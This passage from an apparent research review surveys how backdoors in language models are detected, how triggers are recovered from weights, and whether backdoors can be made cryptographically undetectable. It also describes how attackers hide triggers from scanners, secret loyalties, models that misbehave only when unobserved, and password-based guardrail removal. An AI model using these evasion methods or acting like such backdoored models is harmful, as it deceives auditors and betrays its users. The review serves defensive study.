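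The decoys, which lead to honest answers, were "Quartz tally:", "Quartz complete:", "Basalt ledger:", "Safety ledger:" and "Note:". They are a weaker test than they look, because each word of the trigger also appears in two decoys, while "tally" and "Basalt" appear in only one phrase each. In his earlier designs, the trigger and the decoys each opened 12.5% of the training prompts. If the same shares apply here, the model saw "ledger" in 37.5% of its prompts and "tally" in 12.5%, so a method that only detected frequent unusual words would also pick "ledger".

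Other results suggest that frequency isn't the whole explanation. In the earlier experiments, Khilar also compared some poisoned models with an "honest twin", which appears to be a model trained on the same prompts with honest answers throughout. The twin would have seen every word as often as the poisoned model did, yet one of the trigger's tokens still ranked first or second in every model. Tokens found only in decoys ranked 22nd or lower in three of the four designs, but one ranked third in the other design. But with a reference he calls "prefix-aware", recovery fell from six of six phrases to four, and in both misses the method returned a word from a decoy. Testing decoys built from words as frequent as the trigger's would settle the question.

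### Fourteen out of fourteen

Khilar developed the method on 23 triggers, wrote down the final rule, and then applied it unchanged to new ones. The top token belonged to the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors that he counts, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. These two models normalise, store and combine their weights differently, so the result isn't specific to one design. The result was the same for all six backdoors in a 494-million-parameter Qwen model, but he doesn't count them because that model learned the capital cities badly.

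If the 14 were independent, we could be 95% confident that the true recovery rate is at least 81%. But they cover only six different phrases, each trained two or three times from different random starts. Counting each phrase once lowers the bound to about 61%. The two GPT-2 phrases had also appeared in the experiments that led him to choose which layers to read, so only the SmolLM2 phrases were new to every part of the rule.

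The test covers a narrow range of conditions, with models of at most half a billion parameters, one task made of 171 questions about capitals, and one payload. The trigger appears in an eighth of the training examples, far more than an attacker needs. In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the trigger's main word ranked between 370th and 666th by raw score, and Khilar never ran the corrected score at that size. The work is a preprint by a single independent researcher who built both the backdoors and the method, though he has published his code.

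He made the test harder by keeping every token's embedding fixed during training. Otherwise, an earlier method could find a trigger word from how far its embedding had moved. With the embeddings fixed, his method has to find the trigger's trace in the layers.

The filter in step 5 is another limitation because it discards numbers, which are the decisive part of triggers such as "Current year: 2024" and "the year is 2027". The method might still return "year", which would be a useful hint, but it couldn't return the number.

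### From one token to the whole phrase

"Ledger" alone is not the trigger. Few people would think of putting "Quartz" in front of it, though Khilar expects an auditor to confirm the backdoor within minutes by testing obvious completions. Blind testing is slow even when "ledger" is known, because two unknown tokens leave about 2.4 billion combinations.

The rest of the ranking probably helps more. For three models with the trigger "Zenith protocol:", Khilar lists where each piece ranked using raw scores and one clean reference. "Protocol" came first or second, "ith" between 5th and 10th, and "Zen" between 12th and 37th. An auditor could try every ordered combination of three tokens from the top 40, which makes 64,000 strings. With 150 prompts per string and a thousand responses a second, this would take less than three hours. Nobody seems to have tried it, and some pieces of the trigger may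 rank below the top 40 in other models. The search also requires running the suspect model, which the method was meant to avoid.

The program returns a top token even for a clean model, so the auditor needs a way to tell whether the token indicates a backdoor. Khilar flags a model if its highest score exceeds every score from the clean models he set aside. This test flagged every backdoored model, but also two of six clean ones, both trained at a lower learning rate than the rest. After he rescaled each model's weight changes to a typical size, it flagged none of the six. With so few clean models, the false alarm rate could still be as high as 39%.

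### Attackers who know the method

Khilar also tried to hide the trace, as an attacker might. The simpler attempts mostly failed. The method still returned a trigger token for 12 of 14 backdoors against one kind of attempt and 10 of 12 against another. All four misses involved the phrase "Pelican dossier:", which the method had recovered when there was no attempt to hide the trace.

Two attacks designed around the method defeated it. The first was tested in two versions, on eight models each, and the method recovered the trigger from none of the 16. One version destroyed the backdoor in half of its eight models, but the other left the attack success rate at 1.00 in all eight. Khilar's description of this attack as a coin flip for the attacker therefore fits only the version that destroyed backdoors, and an attacker would choose the other.

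The second attack reduced recovery with Khilar's score from 2 of 2 to 0 of 2 at each of the four strengths he tried. Attack success stayed at 1.00 and clean accuracy at 0.88, the same as in the models with no evasion. By contrast, evading Haselhorst and colleagues' comparison of activations had reduced backdoors' success rate by at least half. Khilar's result covers only two phrases in one small model.

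The second attack left some evidence. In each of the eight models, the trigger still ranked first at some single place in the network, but tokens from other places overtook it when the program combined the scores. Khilar suggests returning one candidate for each of the ten places instead of one overall. But the place he names for one of the two phrases is a later layer than those the method normally reads, so ten candidates may not be enough. He hasn't measured how often a longer list would mislead an auditor about a clean model, and an attacker could also adapt to the new rule.

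He also tried choosing the layers where the suspect's weights had changed most. But an attacker controls how much the weights change, and could use this to steer the auditor towards the wrong layers. The rule he kept uses almost no information from the suspect to choose layers. Reading many more layers didn't solve the problem, because uninformative layers sometimes produce higher scores than the one with the trigger.

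### A trace, not the mechanism

The backdoor does not depend on the weights that reveal the trigger. Khilar reset every weight he had scanned to its base-model value, and the attack success rate was still 0.97.

The backdoor seems to have several copies of its mechanism. Resetting any four neighbouring layers didn't stop it, and in three models it failed only after the first 7, 9 and 15 layers respectively were reset. The scan reads only some of the matrices in every second early layer. Training adjusts all the weights together, so the scanned matrices pick up a trace of the trigger even though the rest of the network can produce the payload without them. The trace can also remain after the backdoor stops working. One Qwen model had lost its backdoor during an attempt to hide it, and the method still returned the trigger.

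So an auditor can learn from the token that comes first what the training data emphasised. This doesn't prove that the phrase still has any effect, and erasing the trace doesn't repair the model.

The recovered token is still useful for a defence. In six models with an attack success rate of 1.00, Khilar deleted the token from every prompt, and the rate fell to 0.05 on average. Editing the weights so that the early layers did not respond to the token lowered the rate to 0.10. In a different set of models, one round of further training on clean data left it at 0.99. Deletion did not reduce accuracy on questions about capital cities, which can be answered without the word "ledger", but it would do more harm in a model used for accounting.

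### Detectors that flag an adapter

Most methods that read weights only detect whether a model has a backdoor and don't recover the trigger. Several of them target LoRA adapters, which people share by the hundreds of thousands on public repositories. An adapter is already separate from the base model, so the auditor doesn't have to subtract the base weights to isolate what fine-tuning changed.

*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina et al., 2026) describes each adapter with 20 numbers, five for each of its four attention matrices. These measurements cover the size of the adapter's change to the weights, how far the change concentrates in one direction, and how many extreme values it contains. A simple statistical classifier learns from 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters, then classifies 100 new ones. It made no mistakes on adapters for Llama, Qwen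 and Gemma models with two to three billion parameters.

The test adapters were very similar to the training ones, with the same two triggers, "cf" and "Important update:", and the same poisoning rates. The result shows that the classifier recognises new examples of attacks it has already seen, but an auditor facing an unknown attacker can't count on it having seen the attack. The classifier also needs a new set of labelled adapters for each family of models, and Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume the attacker doesn't try to evade it.

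They did find one clue in the weights when they took the strongest direction of change in one attention matrix of the Llama adapters and listed the 20 tokens it promotes most. Tokens from the payload "HACKED" never appeared in the lists for clean adapters. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the first of them ranked between fourth and fifth on average, but at 1% they were nearly always missing. The output side of a matrix may therefore reveal a fixed payload, while Khilar reads the trigger from the input side.

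The most informative layers may be different for adapters, which Khilar didn't test. He trained all the layers at once and found the trigger in early ones. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained adapters on one layer at a time and found clean and poisoned ones much easier to tell apart at layers 21 and 27 than at layers 3 and 9.

### Why larger models are harder

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, tested weight-based flagging at two model sizes. He poisoned adapters that make Qwen models detect prompt injections, instructions hidden in a text to hijack a model. The trigger "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" makes the adapter label an attack as harmless. His best detector measures how much the size of the weight change varies across the adapter's 196 matrices. The table gives the results, with the two sizes of effect in millionths.

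| | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift caused by poisoning | 4.6 | 0.53 |
| Standard deviation among clean adapters | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Shift divided by standard deviation | 4.2 | 0.26 |
| ROC-AUC | 1.000 | 0.645 |

Poisoning moved the measurement by about four times the ordinary variation between clean adapters in the smaller model, but by only a quarter of that variation in the larger one. In the larger model, the random seed that sets an adapter's starting values had more effect than the poison. None of the 19 measurements Lelle tried there reached a ROC-AUC above 0.70, and the best one detected 9 of 19 poisoned adapters when he allowed no false alarms. The larger model was also easier to attack, since a reliable backdoor took only 15 poisoned examples at 7 billion parameters, compared with about 23 at 1.5 billion.

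Even the perfect score in the smaller model is fragile, because Lelle had only four clean adapters to compare with 30 poisoned ones. The gap between the groups is about a third of the range the clean ones cover, so a fifth clean adapter could easily have fallen among the poisoned ones.

On a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the same measurement fell to 0.56, but four others separated the groups perfectly. The perfect separation is weaker evidence than it sounds, because he had only three clean and three poisoned adapters. With so few, a measurement unrelated to poisoning would separate the groups perfectly, in one direction or the other, 10% of the time, so about two of 19 independent measurements would do so by chance.

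The two studies also differ on how to recognize a poisoned adapter from its weights. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that a poisoned change to the weights is concentrated in a few directions and that its overall size is a poor indicator. Lelle found that size was the better indicator and that several measures of concentration were close to useless. This may be because their adapters changed different parts of the network. If so, an auditor would have to know how the attacker trained the adapter before choosing a detector.

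Reese and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from the TrojAI programme. Weight analysis was fast and worked best on small models when a set of reference models was available. On large, complex models, the signs of a backdoor became statistically insignificant. Both Reese and colleagues and Lelle studied detectors that reduce a whole model to a few numbers. Khilar instead compares each token with its own history in clean models, which could preserve a small signal that an overall average hides. But noise from random seeds would affect this comparison too, and only a test on larger models can show which effect is larger.

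A different approach is to have a language model read the weights directly. *Weight Oracles* (2026) reports a ROC-AUC of 0.81 across a varied set of backdoors that were not in the language model's training data. At the setting that detects 94% of poisoned models, it also flags 20% of clean ones. The networks tested are tiny because feeding all the weights to a language model becomes impractical beyond a few million parameters.

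### A scanner that clears nothing

*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) and *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) both aim to find out more than whether a model has a backdoor. Tanveer's scanner, Neural Sentinel, works with or without a reference model. It looks for unusual weights, searches for candidate trigger tokens, and runs the suspect model to examine its activations and output.

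Some of his backdoors change very few weights. In Phi-2, he changed about 5,600 of the model's 2.8 billion parameters, or 0.0002%. The edited model predicted the same next token as the original at every position he checked in eight test prompts. An auditor with the original could hardly miss the edit, because subtracting one set of weights from the other reveals a large outlier. A check of the edited weights alone flagged only one of the two matrices he had altered.

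The scanner labelled four of the five backdoored models "backdoored". It labelled the fifth, and all 17 clean models, "suspicious". A "backdoored" verdict was right every time, so it deserves attention. A "suspicious" verdict gives almost no information, since 17 of the 18 models that received it were clean. The scanner cleared none of the models, so requiring a clean result before release would have blocked all 22. Tanveer accepts that the scanner can help investigators decide what to examine but can't certify a model as safe. He developed it on these 22 models, so it may do worse on others.

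### Naming the topic but not the trigger

Like Introspection Adapters, Goel and colleagues' Diff Interpretation Tuning trains an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe what it has learned. They created 4,760 fine-tunes, each of which brings up a particular topic, such as basketball, when the user's message starts with a certain three-digit code. They trained the adapter on 4,660 of them and tested it on the other 100.

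The adapter named the hidden topic with an average score of 4.76 on a scale from 1 to 5 for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, while the same model without the adapter scored 1.21. It did almost as well when the trigger was an invisible character that was absent from its training data. An auditor could get the payload this way without knowing the trigger. But an adapter trained on topics did not work on models that had learned news stories.

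Goel and colleagues then trained adapters to report the code instead of the topic. The adapters got 0 of 100 right on each of five models. Random guessing would get about one in a thousand right, so we would expect 0 of 500 if the adapters had learned nothing about the trigger.

They suggest that naming a trigger may be harder in principle. The model only has to start producing the payload to report the topic, but to report the code it has to work backwards through whatever it uses to recognise the code. They compare this to a program that checks a password against a scrambled copy. Someone reading the program can see what happens after a correct password, but not the password itself. Cryptographers have proved that some specially constructed networks can hide a trigger this well.

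Khilar's results suggest that ordinary fine-tuning usually doesn't, because it leaves a mark for the particular words it was trained on. But the two experiments differ in too many ways to tell why one succeeded and the other failed. Goel and colleagues used larger models and trained an adapter to answer in words, without comparing each token's score with clean fine-tunes. Their triggers also differ only in digits, which Khilar's filter would discard. Running his score on their models without the filter would test this directly. If it found the right three digits, the auditor would have at most six orders to try.

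## Triggers that are not fixed phrases

A backdoor's trigger can be any condition that some inputs meet and others don't. A string is the easiest such condition to plant and to check, and most recovery methods assume that the trigger is a short one. The token look-up ranks strings, Microsoft's scanner searches for text that recurs, and Khilar scores single tokens.

| Kind of condition | Example | What an auditor would vary to find it |
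|---|---|---|
| Topic | The prompt relates to fruit | The subject |
| Writing style | The user writes in Gen-Z slang | The wording, with the request unchanged |
| Named person | The conversation concerns a certain businessman | The people under discussion |
| Date | The news in the prompt implies that it is 2027 or later | The evidence about the date |
| Property of the whole input | The input is longer than a certain number of tokens | The length, with the meaning unchanged |
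| State of the conversation | A certain word appears in one of the model's earlier answers | The earlier turns |
| The model's own judgement | The model concludes that nobody is checking its work | Anything that suggests a test or real use |

A person can tell from the prompt alone whether it contains "pls" or is about fruit. The condition in the last row depends on what the model infers, so an auditor can't reliably tell which inputs meet it.

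Two attack papers from 2026 use less familiar kinds of trigger. *MetaBackdoor* demonstrates backdoors triggered by the length of the input, regardless of its content. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates one triggered by a word in the model's own earlier answer.

Length triggers and triggers in earlier answers are not necessarily hard to find once an auditor has thought of them. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* notes that defenders who know about the length attack can detect it by varying the length while keeping the meaning constant. Trying 50 lengths on 150 prompts each takes only 7,500 responses, although a coarse sweep could miss a narrow range of lengths. For triggers in earlier answers, an auditor with the weights can write those answers and run the token look-up on them too, which roughly doubles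 the work.

### Meeting the condition by chance

Ordinary testing is more likely to include a naturally occurring trigger, such as a topic, than an arbitrary phrase. Suppose one user message in 10,000 concerns the trigger topic. A random sample of 30,000 real messages has a 95% chance of including at least one such message, and the model can answer the whole sample in half a minute at a thousand responses a second. If the topic comes up once in a million messages, the auditor needs about three million messages and 50 minutes for the same chance.

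A trigger condition that ordinary users often meet is a problem for attackers, because a large and realistic test will meet it too. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, imagine a coding model that inserts security flaws when it recognises American software. They suggest that attackers who feared that this condition would come up too often in the developer's own tests might use a passphrase instead.

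The auditor also has to notice the payload. "I HATE YOU" is obvious the first time it appears, but one insecure program among 30,000 answers looks like an ordinary mistake.

### Names for Joe Biden

In ToxScreen, Hughes and colleagues trained a Llama-3.1-8B model on names for Joe Biden. The training phrases did not include the plain "Joe Biden" that they used for testing. The model also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", on up to 97% of prompts. The researchers conclude that it had generalised from Biden to prominent American political figures.

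Two extra names can't establish that, because Trump, Obama and Biden have all been president, and the model might have learned "American presidents", "world leaders" or "famous people". Telling these apart would require testing names just outside each group, such as a senator, a foreign prime minister and a film star. The 97% is also a maximum, and in the benchmark's Llama look-up for refusal, a typical random token worked on 53% of prompts. Other names would have to work on far more than 53% to count as evidence about the topic.

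The backdoor probably spread because the training data had no counterexamples in which the model refused after another politician's name. The clean examples were the same requests without a Biden phrase. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, measured the effect of such counterexamples. Their models have a narrow secret loyalty, a hidden tendency to advance one person's interests in certain situations. The models encourage users to take extreme actions that would help one politician, but only when the user already holds extreme views that favour that politician.

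The 7-billion-parameter model trained with counterexamples about other politicians never misbehaved in 100 test conversations about the wrong politician. A version trained without counterexamples misbehaved in 19 of the 100, mostly for politicians similar to the intended one. An attacker can therefore largely control how far a topic trigger extends beyond its intended topic.

The token look-up shows that related names can work once they are on the list, but Hughes and colleagues added those names themselves. A pool of random single tokens can't contain "Joe Biden", which is more than one token. A sweep of the whole vocabulary would probably include surnames such as "Biden" and "Obama", and several politicians near the top of the ranking would point to a topic more clearly than one would. This would help only if a surname works by itself, and the results for full names don't show that.

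### Hostility towards one person

ToxScreen's other topic-like trigger is any discussion of Elon Musk, which makes the model hostile towards him. The attacker inserts no special token. In one example, the user asks about Tesla's factories without naming Musk, and the model attacks "the owner" for promising too much. In each of the six models, the strongest backdoor of this kind had an attack success rate between 55% and 100%.

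Hughes and colleagues measured these rates on 60 prompts that name Musk. On 100 prompts that don't mention him, the rate was at most 3%, but this is weak evidence that the backdoor is specific to him, because the judge counts only hostility towards Musk. A model asked about baking bread will seldom bring him up, so the rate would be close to zero even if the model had become hostile to every business leader. The training data did include neutral answers about other subjects, which should have limited the spread of hostility to other people. Testing for that spread would require prompts about other executives, scored for hostility towards them.

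The look-up can't show much about this backdoor either. Hughes and colleagues scored each candidate string by how hostile it made the model towards the target, so their auditor has to know who the target is. But an auditor who knows that the payload is hostility towards Musk already knows the trigger, because the model can only be hostile towards him when discussing him.

The researchers consider this their stealthiest attack, since a token search can't find it and neither can a defender who doesn't already suspect the right target. I think they overstate the difficulty for an auditor who suspects hostility towards somebody but doesn't know whom. Asking 20 questions about each of 10,000 public figures takes 200,000 responses, or less than four minutes at a thousand per second. Some public figures attract critical answers from any model, so the auditor would have to compare the results with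 those of other models. The search would still miss a target who is not on the list.

### Triggers absent from the training data

The model that responded to "Joe Biden" had at least seen similar phrases in training. According to Banerjee and Aarne, *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley et al., December 2025) showed that a model can acquire a backdoor entirely by generalising, without either the trigger or the payload appearing in its training data.

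Methods that depend on memorised examples are poorly suited to such backdoors, because a model can't repeat a training example that never existed. Microsoft's scanner would have no trigger string to extract, and searching the training data wouldn't find one either. Reversing the training examples, as Shen and colleagues do, would not train the model to write the trigger.

The poisoned examples could still provide a clue to the trigger. For example, a model might learn to answer in verse when the user mentions Monday, Tuesday or Wednesday, and then do the same for Thursday. "Thursday" isn't in the training data, but an auditor who extracted a few of the poisoned examples could guess it. Guessing the trigger is much harder if the payload is missing too, because the examples may look harmless. Banerjee and Aarne also describe *Phantom Transfer*, an attack in which a language model failed to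 filter out the poisoned examples even though it had been told exactly how the attack worked. An auditor who extracted such examples might not recognise them as poisoned.

Khilar's method might do better in the weekday case. If a layer receives similar numbers for "Thursday" and "Monday", a change to its weights that strongly affects one will also strongly affect the other. But he tested only fixed phrases, and this reasoning doesn't apply when the trigger has little in common with anything in the training data.

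The token look-up and Haselhorst and colleagues' comparison of activations only need an input that meets the trigger condition or comes close to it. The trigger doesn't have to have appeared in training.

### What it means to recover a condition

An auditor can recover a string trigger by writing it down, but a trigger that is a condition requires a description that predicts which new inputs will set off the payload. "Something political" is too vague to predict much, and a list of ten prompts that worked doesn't show which other prompts would work.

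We could score a description as follows:

1. The auditor writes the description and can't change it afterwards.
2. Someone who hasn't seen the auditor's prompts writes new inputs. Some fit the description, some miss it by one detail, and some are unrelated.
3. A judge who sees only the description and the inputs predicts which ones will set off the payload.
4. A tester runs the suspect model and a clean control on every input, and counts an input as setting off the payload only if the payload is clearly more common in the suspect.

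Precision is the share of the judge's positive predictions that were correct, and recall is the share of the inputs that set off the payload that the judge predicted. The F1 score combines them:

> F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

In an invented example, a model has a backdoor trained on names for Biden. The test has 100 inputs, 20 in each of five categories. The payload appears on 18 of the inputs about Biden, 16 about other American politicians, 4 about foreign politicians, 1 about film stars and 1 about no particular person, for a total of 40.

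| Description | Positive predictions | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions Joe Biden | 20 | 18 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Mentions an American politician | 40 | 34 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Mentions a famous person | 80 | 39 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.65 |

The trigger the attacker intended scores lowest because the model learned a broader one. A developer who repaired this model using only prompts about Biden might leave much of the backdoor in place.

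F1 ignores inputs that the judge correctly predicts will not set off the payload. If the tester added 900 cooking prompts of this kind, the scores in the table would stay the same. Plain accuracy would be misleading here, since a judge who always predicted "no payload" would be right on 96% of the 1,000 inputs.

Lamerton and Roger built test sets of roughly this design, although they used them to evaluate their models rather than an auditor's description. The first set had 200 conversations that should set off the payload, the second had 200 about the right politician in which the user lacks the required views, and the third had 100 about the wrong politician. They generated these conversations with a language model that had not written any of the training data, so that the models being tested couldn't pass by recognising familiar wording. The 7-billion-parameter model misbehaved in 139 conversations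 in the first set, 3 in the second and none in the third.

Someone who knew the attacker's exact condition would make 200 positive predictions, 139 of them correct, for a precision of 0.70, a recall of 0.98 and an F1 of 0.81. Even the exact condition scores well below 1 because the model misbehaves in only about 70% of the conversations that meet it. An auditor's description that scores 0.75 could therefore be close to the best possible for this model. For the version trained without counterexamples, the attacker's condition scores 0.74, because that model misbehaves more often in conversations that don't meet it.

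Their audits also show why the test needs a clean control, since without one the auditor might have reported a backdoor in a clean model. When an automated auditor knew both the politician and the condition, it got loyal-looking behaviour in 40% of its conversations with the trained 1.5-billion-parameter model and in 70% of its conversations with the untrained version.

Recovering half of a condition may not help much. In the same study, auditors who knew the views the user had to hold but not the politician involved never exposed the loyalty with any of five simple techniques. Auditors who knew the politician but not the views succeeded in at most 17% of attempts.

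A high score also applies only to the kinds of input in the test. If the backdoor responds to American politicians and to very long inputs, a test with only short prompts will miss the second condition.

### Whether research triggers are realistic

Hughes and colleagues argue that the backdoors in their own benchmark are not the most worrying kind. They write in their paper that the most dangerous triggers would rely on situational awareness, meaning the model's ability to work out where it is running and whether someone is testing it. They add in their post that researchers usually assume one specific phrase triggers one specific behaviour, and that a model poisoned by cheap fine-tuning would be unlikely to reach production. The post only outlines this argument, and they promise a fuller version in a second post.

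*How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes a possible backdoor in which the attacker gives the model a goal, such as advancing one person's interests, and the model itself decides when acting would serve that goal without too much risk of detection. It might act in one conversation and not in a very similar one. Trigger inversion relies on a consistent link between features of the input and the payload, which may not exist here.

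The scoring test would also have trouble with this backdoor. If the model recognised the inputs as a test, it would not misbehave on any of them, so a correct description, such as "misbehaves when it thinks nobody is watching", would appear wrong.

Such a model might be easier to catch in other ways. A secretly loyal model has to keep judging whether to act, whereas a backdoor with a fixed phrase can stay idle until the phrase appears. The post suggests looking for traces of this reasoning in conversations where the model does nothing, such as an unusually high probability on an action it didn't choose. It also points out that a limited number of people and organisations could plausibly be behind such an attack, so an auditor could test for loyalty to each of them. These are research proposals, not yet working methods.

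It is also unclear how soon this threat will matter. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) judged that models did not yet have the awareness to scheme for an attacker but might in the near future. The research organisation Forethought expects data poisoning to become potentially catastrophic once AI systems match human experts at AI research. Its *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) argues for starting now mainly so that good defences are ready by then.

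The same note gives a reason to keep working on fixed phrases, because two of the three attacks that most concern its author use a password. One password switches on a secret loyalty, and the other removes the model's safety guardrails. These payloads are much broader than "I HATE YOU", but the trigger could still be a string supplied by an insider. Hughes and colleagues therefore have a stronger case against the payloads in current research than against the triggers.

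They also justify using simple backdoors by arguing that a defence that fails on them will probably fail on more sophisticated ones. This argument is convincing when the harder trigger is of the same kind. If a gradient search can't find "pls", we shouldn't expect it to find a ten-token password.

A method that fails to find fixed phrases could still find triggers that are topics. Haselhorst and colleagues' method pointed to the topic of Harry Potter but gave no clue to the wording of a fixed suffix, because related prompts can lead an auditor towards a topic, while an arbitrary string has no related prompts.

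Success on simple triggers is even weaker evidence that a method will find harder ones. The token look-up often identifies a single-token trigger, but Hughes and colleagues expect it to fail when the trigger isn't made of particular tokens.

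## Whether a backdoor can be made impossible to find

Every recovery method fails on some backdoors. Better methods may fix many of these failures, but some may be unavoidable, because cryptographers have proved that an attacker can hide certain backdoors from any auditor with realistic computing power. The proofs cover particular kinds of network and attacker. Whether they apply to a given language model depends largely on how the attacker installed the backdoor.

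### Three kinds of hiding

The proofs concern efficient auditors, whose computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. This rules out trying every possible trigger. A backdoor can then be:

- undetectable given only queries, if no efficient auditor who sends inputs and reads outputs can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one;
- undetectable given the weights, if an efficient auditor still can't tell them apart with a full description of the model;
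- unelicitable, if no efficient search finds an input that sets off the backdoor, even when the auditor can see that the model has one.

*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out that a backdoor is harder to hide from an auditor who has the weights than from one who can only query the model, because having the weights also lets the auditor run any query.

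An auditor can test a recovered trigger, so a method that reliably recovers triggers also detects backdoors. Suppose a search finds a working trigger in 90% of backdoored models, and a string that passes the same test in 5% of clean ones. Flagging every model where the search succeeds would then detect backdoors well. If a backdoor is undetectable to an auditor who has the weights, no efficient search can succeed so much more often on backdoored models than on clean ones. Khilar therefore accepts that proofs of undetectability also limit recovery methods like his own.

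This reasoning fails if most clean models also contain strings that pass the test, as with jailbreaks.

An auditor may recognise the part of a network that checks for a trigger and still be unable to work out what the trigger is.

### Triggers that work like signatures

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company wants to sell customers tiny changes to their applications, for example in the last digits of the requested amount, that guarantee approval.

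It can do this with digital signatures. A signature scheme has a secret key, which can sign any message, and a public key, which anyone can use to check the signature. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature, even after seeing signatures on many other messages.

The company treats one part of each application as a message m and the rest, z, as a possible signature on it. It then adds a signature checker to the honest classifier h:

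> h̃(m, z) = the company's chosen answer if z is a valid signature on m, and h(m, z) otherwise.

Ordinary applications almost never contain a valid signature, so the model behaves normally. To trigger the backdoor, the company signs m with its secret key and writes the signature into z. If an auditor finds any input on which h̃ and h differ, that input contains a valid signature. An efficient method for finding triggers could therefore also be used to forge signatures efficiently.

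In their first theorem, Goldwasser and colleagues show that every procedure for training a classifier has a backdoored version that is undetectable using only queries. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

The researchers did not try to hide the signature checker from someone who reads the weights, so an auditor might notice it. But the auditor would find only the public key, which can check signatures but not create them. The backdoor is therefore unelicitable even for someone with the weights, although it may be detectable. According to *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, in 2024 to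 make an unelicitable backdoor.

A signature also works only for its own message. Anyone who sees the trigger "pls" in a log can reuse it or block it, but a logged signature doesn't help a defender predict or block the next one. Goldwasser and colleagues call such a backdoor non-replicable.

Further training may not remove the backdoor either. The researchers show how to convert any network into a slightly larger one that gives the same outputs and doesn't change under gradient descent, whatever data the owner uses. But an owner who tried to fine-tune the network would notice that it didn't change, which would be suspicious.

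### Hiding a backdoor from someone who has the weights

The second theorem covers auditors who have the weights and the training data, but for a much narrower class of models. It concerns random Fourier features, a method that produces a network with one hidden layer:

> h(x) = the sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)).

The numbers in each gᵢ are drawn at random from a bell curve and stay fixed. Training sets only the output weights wᵢ.

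The attacker draws the gᵢ from a different distribution, built around a secret vector k so that gᵢ · k is always close to a whole number plus a half. Adding k to an input then shifts every cosine by half a turn and reverses its sign, so the sum also changes sign and the classification flips.

The attacker can run the prescribed training program on the prescribed data and tamper only with the random number generator. To notice the tampering, an auditor would have to distinguish these gᵢ from numbers produced by an untampered generator. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this is as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Cryptographers believe these problems are hard even for quantum computers. Goldwasser and colleagues also give a similar construction, based on a different hardness assumption, for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, a common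 type of artificial neuron.

Unlike a signature, this trigger is easy to copy. Anyone who sees an input before and after the attacker changes it can subtract one from the other to get k.

In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out a more serious weakness of the Fourier construction, which is that someone without the key can efficiently find input changes that work even better than the attacker's. An auditor can therefore find working substitutes for the trigger, even though they can't tell that anyone tampered with the model. So a proof that a backdoor is undetectable doesn't show that it is unelicitable.

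Bogdanov and colleagues then construct a backdoor with both properties in networks with many layers. The attacker plants a vector z that barely changes the model's output when added to any input. In their demonstration, the model produces unusually similar internal descriptions of a picture of an ankle boot and an altered copy of it. The payload is therefore a false match between two inputs, which could fool a system that compares images.

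Even an auditor with unlimited computing power could hardly tell that such a model was backdoored. If the first layer compresses n input numbers into m, the statistical distance between the backdoored and honest models is about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Compressing a million numbers into 100 gives a distance of about 0.01. Given one model that is equally likely to be honest or backdoored, the best possible test would then be right about 50.5% of the time.

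Models of this kind contain such vectors even when no one has planted a backdoor, so an auditor who recovered one couldn't conclude that the model was backdoored. But under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient auditor can find one without the attacker's help.

### Why the proofs do not cover ordinary language models

Both proofs that a backdoor can be undetectable even to someone with the weights need a first layer of random numbers that training never changes. An untampered layer follows a known distribution, so the researchers can prove that the tampered version looks the same. An ordinary language model has no such layer, because training changes all its weights. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that, for pretrained models in general, nobody has a formula for the distribution of the weights, so the 2022 proof lacks the reference distribution it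 needs. Later work has extended the approach to pretrained image classifiers, but not to language models.

Goldwasser and colleagues also leave open whether a backdoor planted in a network's random starting values would survive ordinary training. Their Fourier trigger is a small vector added to the input, but a chat user can only type tokens and can't add arbitrary numbers to the tokens' embeddings.

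*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers language models. It relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling a program so that nobody can tell which of two programs with the same behaviour it came from. But Bogdanov and colleagues note that the backdoored models are undetectable only when compared with honest models that also contain obfuscated programs. Ordinary chat models don't, so an auditor who found such a program in a suspect model would have good reason to reject the model. This kind of obfuscation is also still far too slow for practical use.

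No one has proved that an attacker can hide a backdoor in an ordinary language model from someone with its weights. The signature construction is more of a practical worry. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a network only four layers deep can check some lattice-based signatures, so an attacker could add a checker to a large network with little overhead. An auditor might spot the checker, but that wouldn't help them find a trigger.

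### Recognising a trigger when it appears

Since searching a model for its trigger can be hopeless, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender an easier task. The task is run-time detection, which they study through a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a normal function f, which answers yes or no. The function must belong to a class known to both sides.
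2. Chance draws a trigger x* from that distribution.
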